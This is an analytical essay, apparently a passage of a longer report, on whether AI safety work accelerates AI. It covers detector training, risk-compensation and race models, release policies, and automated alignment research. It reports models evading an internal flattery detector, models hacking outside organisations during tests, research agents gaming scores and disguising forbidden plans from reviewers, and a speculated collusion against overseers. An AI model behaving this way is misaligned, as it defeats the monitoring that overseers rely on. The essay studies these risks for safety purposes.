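H3's designers used interpretability to decide what to build, then trained the network in the usual way. Researchers can also use interpretability during training. If they find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model flatters its user, they could remove the training examples that strengthen the pattern, or reduce the reward whenever it appears. The same procedure would work for a pattern that accompanies careless arithmetic, so a tool developed to prevent flattery could also raise test scores.

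The main objection is that training a model against a detector can ruin the detector. A model penalised when the detector finds flattery can improve its reward either by flattering people less or by continuing to flatter them with internal activity that the detector misses. In the second case, researchers have a flattering model and a detector that shows no problem. If they train future models the same way, they also lose a means of checking those. This is the main way that using interpretability to improve capabilities could damage its use for safety, rather than merely speed up AI.

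Process reward models and DeepSeek's helpfulness rewards show that models learn to exploit a trained judge of their text. A detector of internal activity might be harder to exploit, because the model may need that activity to do the task. It might also be easier, because a large network can represent the same thing in many ways. Using the detector to remove training examples is less risky, since training doesn't reward the model for changing what the detector reads. Some of the risk returns if researchers repeat the process many times and keep the model with the best detector score.

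Researchers could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking. If the first detector found less flattery after training, but the second detector and human readers found as much as before, researchers would know that the model had learned to evade the first. This safeguard works only if the two detectors have different weaknesses and the developer resists training on the second as well.

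## How safeguards and testing affect what gets released

A safety method can speed up the spread of AI even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. Suppose a company has finished a model but worries that some customers would use it to write malware. If a filter blocks most malware requests, the company may release the model sooner, or sell it to everyone instead of a few vetted customers. Reassuring test results can have the same effect, while alarming ones can lead the company to delay or restrict the release.

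People in the industry accept that safety work has widened the use of AI, and some count this as an achievement. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists greater uptake of AI around the world among the results of successful safety work. It is unclear how much of the uptake safety work caused, since models also became far more capable in the same years.

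### Hazard per use and amount of use

The total risk from a product can be written as

R = h × q

where h is the hazard, meaning the expected harm per use, and q is the number of uses. Suppose a chatbot causes 2 serious incidents per million conversations and has 10 million conversations a month, which makes 20 incidents. A safeguard then halves the hazard to 1 per million. The company is now confident enough to open the chatbot to the public, and use triples to 30 million conversations. There are 30 incidents a month, half as many again as before, although each conversation is twice as safe.

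A safeguard reduces the total hazard only if use grows by a smaller factor than the hazard per use shrinks. If the safeguard halves the hazard per use, the total stays the same when use doubles. With a 90% reduction, use can grow tenfold before the total returns to its original level, but with a 10% reduction it can grow by only about 11%.

Laukkonen and colleagues report that current models reject more than 97% of harmful requests, whereas the first language models rejected almost none. If the requests in those tests were a fair sample of real misuse, the hazard per user would have fallen to about a thirtieth of its earlier level. But more than a billion people now use standalone AI systems each month, and the early models probably had fewer than about 30 million users, so total misuse would still be higher than before. The true hazard has probably fallen by less, because determined attackers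 are harder to refuse than test prompts, and a harmful answer from a current model can do more damage than one from GPT-3. However, most of the growth in use might have happened without the safeguards, in which case this calculation would be weak evidence of their effect.

The formula also treats h as fixed, although it usually changes with q. A restricted product's first customers tend to be firms the developer has checked, and a public release lets in people the developer would have turned away.

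Counting competitors' incidents can reverse the answer. In the example, the company gained 20 million conversations. If those users would otherwise have gone to a competitor whose chatbot had no safeguard and caused 2 incidents per million conversations, the release cuts the total across both products from 60 incidents to 30, even though the company's own total rises by half. A critic who counts only the company's incidents would draw the wrong conclusion.

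Some harm also happens before any release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026, including some in which models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Developers run such tests to discover hazards, but each run can itself cause harm. A developer that runs ten times as many tests needs containment that allows a tenth as many break-ins per run to keep the expected total the same.

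### Safer cars and riskier driving

When people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, economists call it risk compensation. In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Researchers have since found signs of the same response to airbags. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. It adds that safety improvements usually turn out to have some net benefit when measured.

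Accident figures alone can be misleading because they mix the effect of safety equipment with differences between the people who buy it. If careful drivers buy the safest cars, those cars will have few accidents even if the equipment does nothing, while if drivers who plan to take risks buy them, good equipment will look useless. Hoy and colleagues (2023) separate the effect of the equipment from the differences between buyers.

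The same problem would arise in any comparison of AI companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious developers will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless developers will. A low accident rate among the adopters could then be due more to their caution than to the standards.

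*Notes on risk compensation* offers a reason why racing drivers might respond more to safety improvements than ordinary drivers do. A commuter saves only a few minutes by driving as recklessly as possible, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Safety concerns hold racing drivers back from something they badly want, so they use any safety improvement to go faster. AI companies in a close race look more like racing drivers than commuters.

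### How far a single developer goes

The essay turns this idea into a model with one AI developer. People outside the company do an amount of safety work S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is

P = exp(−C/S)

More capability therefore lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. If the world survives, the company gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without its system. A catastrophe counts as zero. The company wants to make P × (C + k) as large as possible. A small increase in C raises the benefit by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The company stops where these are equal, which gives

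C = S − k

or no deployment at all if S is less than k.

If k = 1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. If outsiders doubled the safety work, S, to 4 and the company kept C at 1, the chance would rise to 78%. But the company would then choose C = 3, and the chance would fall to 47%. The company would be better off by its own standards, because its expected benefit would rise from about 1.2 to 1.9.

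Doubling safety work (S) lets the company double capability (C) at the same risk. A company with k = 0, which thinks life without its system is as bad as a catastrophe, doubles C when S doubles, so its chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. A company with a positive k has more to lose, so it starts out more cautious, but it more than doubles C when S doubles, and the risk rises.

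This result holds only if extra capability always brings further gains. If capability beyond some point is useless or costs more than it brings in, the company stops there, and further safety work reduces risk, as people expect. In the table, k stays at 1, and the assumption is that raising C above 3 brings no net gain.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
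| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

Aviation seems to have followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements led to more deaths because they made flying common. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by taking more risks in response.

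The essay's author doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI, but suggests that preference training may be an example, since more reliable models may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. A commenter objected that AI companies were not holding back much. If a company would release the same system with or without a safeguard, the safeguard simply makes the release safer. The author largely agreed about the present, but expected compensation to become stronger once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with serious danger, because companies would then hold back more.

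Another commenter worried about people overrating a safety measure. If the company in the model thinks S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k. With S = 2 and k = 1, it picks C = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 61% to 22%. A test that corrects this mistake lowers the risk by leading the company to choose a less dangerous system, even though it doesn't make any given system safer. This is a reason to treat testing separately from safeguards. The first commenter similarly argued that much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are, which makes it less likely that one overconfident company goes ahead alone.

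### Companies and states in a race

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled competition between several developers in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, worked with Trager to build an interactive version of the model. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

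In the model, each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk gets a better system if no disaster happens, and a better system helps it beat its rivals. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster to reach a performance of 50. A safety discovery then lets it either keep that performance at a 5% risk or reach 70 at the same 10% risk. If it expects its rivals to go for 70, staying at 50 probably means losing. When all the companies reason this way, they end up with stronger systems and the same risk of disaster as before.

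Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* shows that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety discovery if companies care somewhat about safety and so are holding back on performance. The discovery raises total risk only if two further assumptions hold: the improvement works at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and thinks this outcome is highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore supports critics who say that safety research may achieve nothing, but gives little support to those who say it increases risk.

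The model also implies, oddly, that safety research is most useful when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies already push performance until any further increase would be prohibitively expensive. They cannot respond to a safety improvement by raising performance, so all of it goes towards lowering risk. More careful companies may offset a small improvement by raising performance, and only an improvement large enough to take them to the same limit is sure to lower risk.

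This depends on the limit on performance staying fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model leaves out safety work that raises the limit by leading researchers to new technologies. It expects such work to cause some compensation even among reckless companies, though probably less than among companies that are holding back. Preference training is the obvious candidate for such work, so the model omits part of the mechanism that critics complain about most.

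Companies also deliberately try to reduce the tradeoff between safety and performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. It mentions models that reason in text, which perform better and are easier to oversee. Developers are more likely to adopt a safe design if it sacrifices less performance. In a race, though, they may use part of that performance gain to build a riskier system.

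Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race between two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A safety improvement can raise the total risk in this race, because a state may then deploy a more dangerous version than it would have dared to use before. Once the technology is safe enough, every further improvement lowers the risk. This point comes sooner when the states are more hostile to each other, because a hostile state will use the dangerous version anyway, so the improvement has little effect on its decision. However, hostility itself never makes a disaster less likely in the model. Stafford and colleagues treat a rise in risk as a more realistic possibility than Modeling Cooperation does, probably because their states can decide not to deploy at all, and a safety improvement can change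 that decision.

### When safety competes with speed for money

In the models discussed so far, companies mostly receive safety improvements from outside, but they also have to pay for safety themselves. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer divides its resources between safety and performance, and safety can become more expensive as performance rises. A number θ sets the strength of this effect. If θ is 0.5, a 10% gain in performance reduces the developer's safety by about 5% unless it also spends more on safety.

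*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, money spent on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Money spent on safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival, whereas the critics claim that safety work speeds AI up.

Adding companies makes the race faster and more dangerous because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that companies may as well take part because a catastrophe would hit them either way. For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of going badly whoever builds it. If it goes well, its developer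 gains 20, and if it goes badly, every company loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, compared with −30 for a company that stays out while another builds it. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let another company do so.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. When there are too many, it raises the risk. A research result that let companies get the same protection for less money would free resources in a similar way. If it worked like extra funding, its effect on risk would depend on the number of companies in the race as well as the quality of the research.

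The paper also finds that a company can benefit from credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals should then slow down too. This prediction can be tested against the delays that companies announced in 2026.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

Several AI companies have policies that tie releases to safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic tests each model for dangerous abilities and promises not to release one that is too risky until sufficient protections are in place. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes the policy's safety levels. A model at AI Safety Level 2 might give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A model at Level 3 could significantly help someone with basic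 technical knowledge make them. If Anthropic doesn't have the protections for Level 3 ready, it has to weaken the model or postpone its release.

Under a policy like this, better safeguards let developers release models sooner, almost by definition. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic used its Level 3 protections, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. If the protections had taken three more months to develop and Anthropic had kept to its policy, customers would have waited that much longer for the model or received a weaker one.

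But Anthropic might not have kept to its policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the 2023 version promised to define Level 4, including warning signs to test for, before the company reached Level 3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy gave general thresholds for Level 4 but not the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was out of date and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. If Anthropic would rather revise a commitment than delay a launch, the safeguards didn't speed up the release of Opus 4 and only made it less dangerous, which is the best case for safety work.

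By 2026, developers were matching safeguards to customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its cyber functions restricted. This lets a developer offer a more hazardous version to a few users and a safer one to many. It is probably the clearest case of safeguards widening a release, because the model's underlying abilities are the same for both groups. Even so, the safeguards explain the wider release only to the extent that the company would have kept the model from the public without them.

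A narrow release can also have other causes. When the first details of Mythos leaked, Anthropic was giving access to people working in cybersecurity. Caution may have been one reason, but *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* notes that the model was also large and expensive to run, and that the cost was plausibly limiting a wider release. If so, cheaper computing might have contributed as much as safeguards to the public release of later versions. Internal launch plans would help separate these causes, especially if they gave release dates both with and without the safeguards.

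### Delays in 2025 and 2026

In other cases, testing has delayed a release, sometimes only briefly. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway and later described the decision as painful. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

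The tests delayed this release because the company had been about to launch. If the company had been too worried to launch, the same tests with the same result would have brought the release forward. Whether testing speeds up or delays a release therefore depends on what the company would have done without the results. In both situations, testing can lower the risk if the company acts on what it finds.

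OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A filter on customers' requests would not have solved the problem, because the concern was about what the model did without permission.

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his explanation that no particular incident prompted the delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wanted the industry to "slow down enough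 to navigate it safely".

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. The waiting period limits use inside the company, where a model can do harm or speed up AI development before any customer sees it. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". But the pause has limits, because Anthropic had continued to release updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

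Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic may recover some of the loss, though, because it can use the time to prepare and moves staff and computing power to safety in the meantime.

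Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. This is weak evidence, because it is one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks. But if investors reward caution, companies have less reason to skimp on safety than they do in the race models.

These cases contradict the claim that safety work always speeds up AI. Safety findings stopped one model's release and delayed another's, and a general concern for safety delayed the training of a third. Such cases may also be easier to notice than those in which safety work sped up a release. A company that postpones a launch has to explain why, and gains some credit for doing so, whereas a company that launches a month early because a filter works well has no reason to mention it. A count of public announcements would therefore overstate how much safety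 work slows AI.

The delays also weaken the objection that AI companies aren't holding back and so have nothing to compensate for. By late 2026, at least two leading companies were holding back models or training runs for safety reasons, so a new safeguard could lead directly to a release. Anthropic's delay will last longer than six weeks if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, so that progress will help decide when training starts. Anthropic will have lost at least six weeks compared with a company that had no safety concerns, but it may start sooner than a company that had the same concerns and no safety researchers.

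## Using AI systems to do safety research

When a company holds back a model until its safety research catches up, it has a strong reason to do that research faster. The leading laboratories hope to do this by giving much of the work to AI systems. But a model good enough to do safety research can also help build a more capable model.

### The plan from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposes building an AI system that can do alignment research faster and better than people can. They proposed this because they knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. The system would help to align its successor, which would help to align the next, while human researchers gradually moved from producing research to reviewing it.

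They expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one because it could be fairly narrow. It would have to write code and reason in text but would not need free use of the internet. They also thought that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. OpenAI had some evidence for this. It had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. This shows that AI help improves checking but not that it makes checking reliable, since someone who goes from finding two flaws in ten to finding three still misses most of them. The three also admitted that the plan might fail at the first step, because the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be dangerous if it was badly aligned.

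OpenAI made the plan a formal programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which would have a share of the company's computing power and four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Leike later joined Anthropic, which had several projects of this kind by 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias and flattery in other models with little human help. Anthropic also built agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company was interested in such agents because AI models were already helping to develop their successors, and it wanted to know whether they could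 help alignment researchers as much.

Safety research and capability research require largely the same skills. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides both into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An agent that can repair a training script and work out why a score fell is useful whether the score measures honesty or programming.

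### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most detailed results so far. They chose ten known faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and revealing private information. For each fault, they picked a small open model (roughly two to seven billion parameters) and asked a team of AI agents to train the fault out of it.

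The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the score where the other four could read and build on it.

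The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 0.75 of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so an agent could not get a good score by fixing a fault in only one setting. For example, if a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on the third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.4. If the method had not helped on the third test, the geometric mean would be zero.

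The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the tests. The researchers also rejected any method that lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following so much that the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. A method that lowered scores modestly could still pass.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement persisted when the researchers tried their selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also tested the methods in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. Variety in the tests mattered, because methods developed against a single test did not generalise.

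### How the agents compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

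The comparison favored the agents, which saw their scores and tried again, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. If chance varied the scores with a standard deviation of about five points, the best-scoring of 150 equally good methods would appear about 13 points better than it was. Luck of that size could not explain the difference on deception, but it could decide a closer comparison. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct. They conclude that agents can find promising methods in greater numbers than people can, leaving people to choose the tests and refine the results.

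Chen and colleagues learned more about what human researchers add from a second experiment, in which they started 30 new runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, all 60 runs began with a survey of earlier research, so the agents always had human ideas to draw on, and they relied on those ideas heavily. For the power-seeking fault, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, a descendant of preference training. When the researchers ran the agents without the survey on one fault, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single run.

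The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

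In the trial closest to the laboratories' plan, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve the alignment of a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and its best attempt used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had chosen its data by repeatedly checking scores on the same kind of test, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The result suggests that one stage of the work can be done with little data and time, but it does not show that 2,400 examples can replace everything Anthropic did.

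Chen and colleagues narrowed their claims after the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out in August 2026. They dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". They also changed the text to say that the methods "largely" preserve capability, not that they preserve it. These changes fit the limits the researchers list. They worked only on faults that existing tests can measure, did not check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, and may have missed damage to abilities they did not test.

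### How much of the research AI already does

The procedure does not depend on the tests being about safety. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and a developer could use it to improve a model's programming by replacing the deception tests with programming tests. The laboratories also want to automate this kind of work. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away.

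Outsiders have trouble telling how far the laboratories have got, because the published figures measure different things. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates half of the company's new code. They also cite a statement by Amodei that some of the strongest engineers he knows now leave almost all their coding to AI. Neither the share of code generated by AI nor one manager's impression measures how much faster research has become.

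AI can write a large share of researchers' code while speeding up their work only a little. Suppose researchers spend a third of their time writing code, and AI takes over half of that without taking up any of their time. Their work then takes five-sixths as long, so they are 1.2 times as fast. If AI took over all the coding, they would be 1.5 times as fast. To double their speed, it would also have to do a good part of choosing experiments and interpreting results, and researchers would have to spend little of the saved time checking its work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year doesn't show how much AI sped up researchers either, because it measures the models' progress and includes the effects of more computing power and more staff.

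The most useful evidence in the dispute over safety research would be a comparison of how much AI speeds up safety research and how much it speeds up other AI research. If AI doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 1.3 times as fast, safety would fall behind even though both sped up. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two speed-ups differ, and recommend that companies test AI systems on both kinds of research and survey staff to find out. A better but more expensive method would be an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to people working with or without AI help.

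### A chain of models

The plan depends on more than speed. Sam Marks of Anthropic defended a version of it in his replies to Ngo's *What just happened?*. He imagines AI systems arriving in generations, and says that each generation must not succeed in taking over and must be useful enough to help people make sure the next one meets the same two conditions. Useful here means having the necessary skill and not sabotaging the work.

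Marks expects the first condition to hold for different reasons at different times. Current systems can't take over, but later ones might be able to, so safety would then depend on whether they were inclined to, how well safeguards restrained them, and how well the rest of the world was protected against cyberattacks. He argues that if the plan has any chance of working, small improvements matter a great deal, such as making the next model slightly less inclined to sabotage safety research.

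Small differences in reliability compound over a chain of generations. If each of ten generations had an independent 95% chance of meeting both conditions, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% each, they would all succeed about 90% of the time. The plan is therefore demanding, because even a fairly reliable method can fail in at least one generation.

Ngo first objects that nobody has a solid signal of how close a takeover is, so a company could keep believing its plan was working until the day it failed. He would rather ask whether an AI system gains more power on its own behalf than people gain by using it, though he admits this is hard to define. He also doubts that failures would be independent. Anthropic gives its models a strong shared character, which Ngo thinks could help many copies cooperate against their overseers. He guesses that Anthropic has no compelling reason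 to believe its models haven't already subverted part of its computing infrastructure, but he offers no evidence that they have.

Events in 2026 partly support him. After models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. But the company learned of the problem from failures that fell far short of a takeover, and it added tests in response. Marks's plan requires such failures to keep appearing while they are still small, and a model that was more capable and better at hiding might not produce them.

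Ngo's second objection is that automating alignment research will speed up self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, much more than supporters of automating this research expect. He writes that making a model better at alignment research is "obviously extremely similar" to making it better at capability research. He thinks that if laboratories had started automating alignment research a few years earlier, the work could easily have led them to invent reasoning models, especially if they had wanted better reasoning about concepts.

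His example is hypothetical, although OpenAI's work on checking mathematical reasoning shows that safety researchers were interested in that area. A supporter can reply that companies are automating AI research for commercial reasons anyway, so an alignment team that uses the resulting agents adds little to capabilities. That reply applies to a team that borrows the company's existing agents, but not to one that trains models to be better at research, because the company can then use those models for other work too.

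### Which results are easier to check

The plan reduces risk only if AI speeds up safety research early enough compared with capability research. Each experiment on the faults that Chen and colleagues studied took half an hour on one chip, whereas many capability gains require far larger training runs. A shortage of computing power could therefore hold back automated capability research more than this kind of safety research.

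Other safety problems are slower to study. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when an agent has worked on something for days. Their five agents tested about 150 methods per fault in at most two days. If each test took three days, the same agents would need three months to run as many, unless each ran several tests at once. The researchers worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Capability researchers also face slow experiments, but they can often test an idea on a small model to predict how it will do on a large one. Safety researchers can't use a small model to study a fault that only very capable models can have.

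Mistakes are also harder to notice in safety research. An error in trying to improve a model's programming usually lowers its score, but an agent trying to make a model honest could accidentally teach it to recognise honesty tests, which would raise its score. In their trial with Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting methods that made the model more aware of being tested, but that check also depends on a measurement. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

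*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, develops this worry. It focuses on research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. It sets aside the possibilities that AI systems sabotage their research, or that they find no solution and say so. Much alignment research involves judgements with no clear right answer, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe to release. If AI systems make the same mistake throughout a large body of such research, a company could release a dangerous model, believing it had proved the model safe.

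This conflicts with OpenAI's 2022 assumption that alignment research is much easier to judge than to produce. Chen and colleagues avoid the conflict by using tests to decide which methods work, and they accept that their results may not carry over to research without such tests. Marks cannot do this, because much of the work he wants from AI is hard to score, such as writing a report that gives people an accurate picture of what went wrong in an incident. He thinks AI has so far sped up this kind of work much less than work with checkable results.

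Researchers could test OpenAI's assumption by planting errors in safety studies and comparing how many are found by reviewers with and without AI help. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make on their own, so a high detection rate would be less informative than a low one. On present evidence, AI can speed up safety research about as early as capability research where a fault is known and tests for it exist. The speedup seems likely to come later where people have to judge the result, as they do for most of the evidence that a new kind of model is safe.

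### The product as its own repairer

Automated alignment research fits Ellul's description of self-augmentation unusually well. The car-crushing plants in his example did nothing to improve the next car, but Anthropic both sells Claude and uses it to correct faults in Claude. A more capable model is therefore a better product and also better at correcting faults. It may also have new faults, which give the company a reason to want a model that is even better at correcting them.

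The experiment with human ideas also fits his view that individual talent matters little. The agents relied on methods that already dominated the literature, which fits his view that existing technique determines what comes next.

Ellul's account fits less well on the question of who decides. In his account nobody plans the whole, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose this route openly and named its main risks beforehand. People also chose the ten faults, wrote the tests and ruled out methods that damaged capability. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject unoriginal proposals, the agents moved away from the standard methods. The researchers tried this on two faults, and the results in the Petri tests were much better for one and worse for the other.

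## Measuring whether a safety result is more than a capability gain

Chen and colleagues screened their agents' methods with a rule that excluded methods that clearly damaged capability but not ones that greatly improved it. That suits a developer who wants to avoid losing capability, but someone who wants to know whether safety research speeds AI up also needs to see the gains.

### Capabilities externalities

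Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, asked safety researchers to report a model's general capabilities along with its safety score. A new model that scores higher on a safety test may be otherwise no more capable than the old one, or it may also be better at tasks in general. They call the general improvement in the second case a capabilities externality. The second model could still be safer overall, but its safety score can't establish this, because a more intelligent model avoids accidents more easily and can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

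Safety scores often rise without any safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those in its training data. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tend to be better at this too. Suppose that ten extra points of accuracy usually come with five extra points of anomaly detection. A method that raises both by those amounts has made the model no safer than ordinary progress would have, but one that raises detection by five points without changing accuracy has improved safety beyond what ordinary progress would deliver. Hendrycks and Mazeika's results for ImageNet models show that such methods exist.

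They recommend measuring a method's effect on both its safety goal and standard measures of capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or rewards in Atari games. They want safety research to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio, and they want cautious researchers to avoid raising capability at all. They give no formula for the ratio, and dividing one test score by the other would give a result that depends on the units of the two tests.

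Some popular safety goals do poorly by this standard. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise working on the other two. They also object to training on people's preferences about everyday tasks, because users prefer smarter models. One objection to their view is that researchers need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. They reply that the rest of the field will build those models anyway.

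### How authors answered the questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their advice into a questionnaire for authors to attach to their papers. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capability. These include how the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks (risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential), whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, efficiency or following instructions, and whether the safety gain results from a capability gain.

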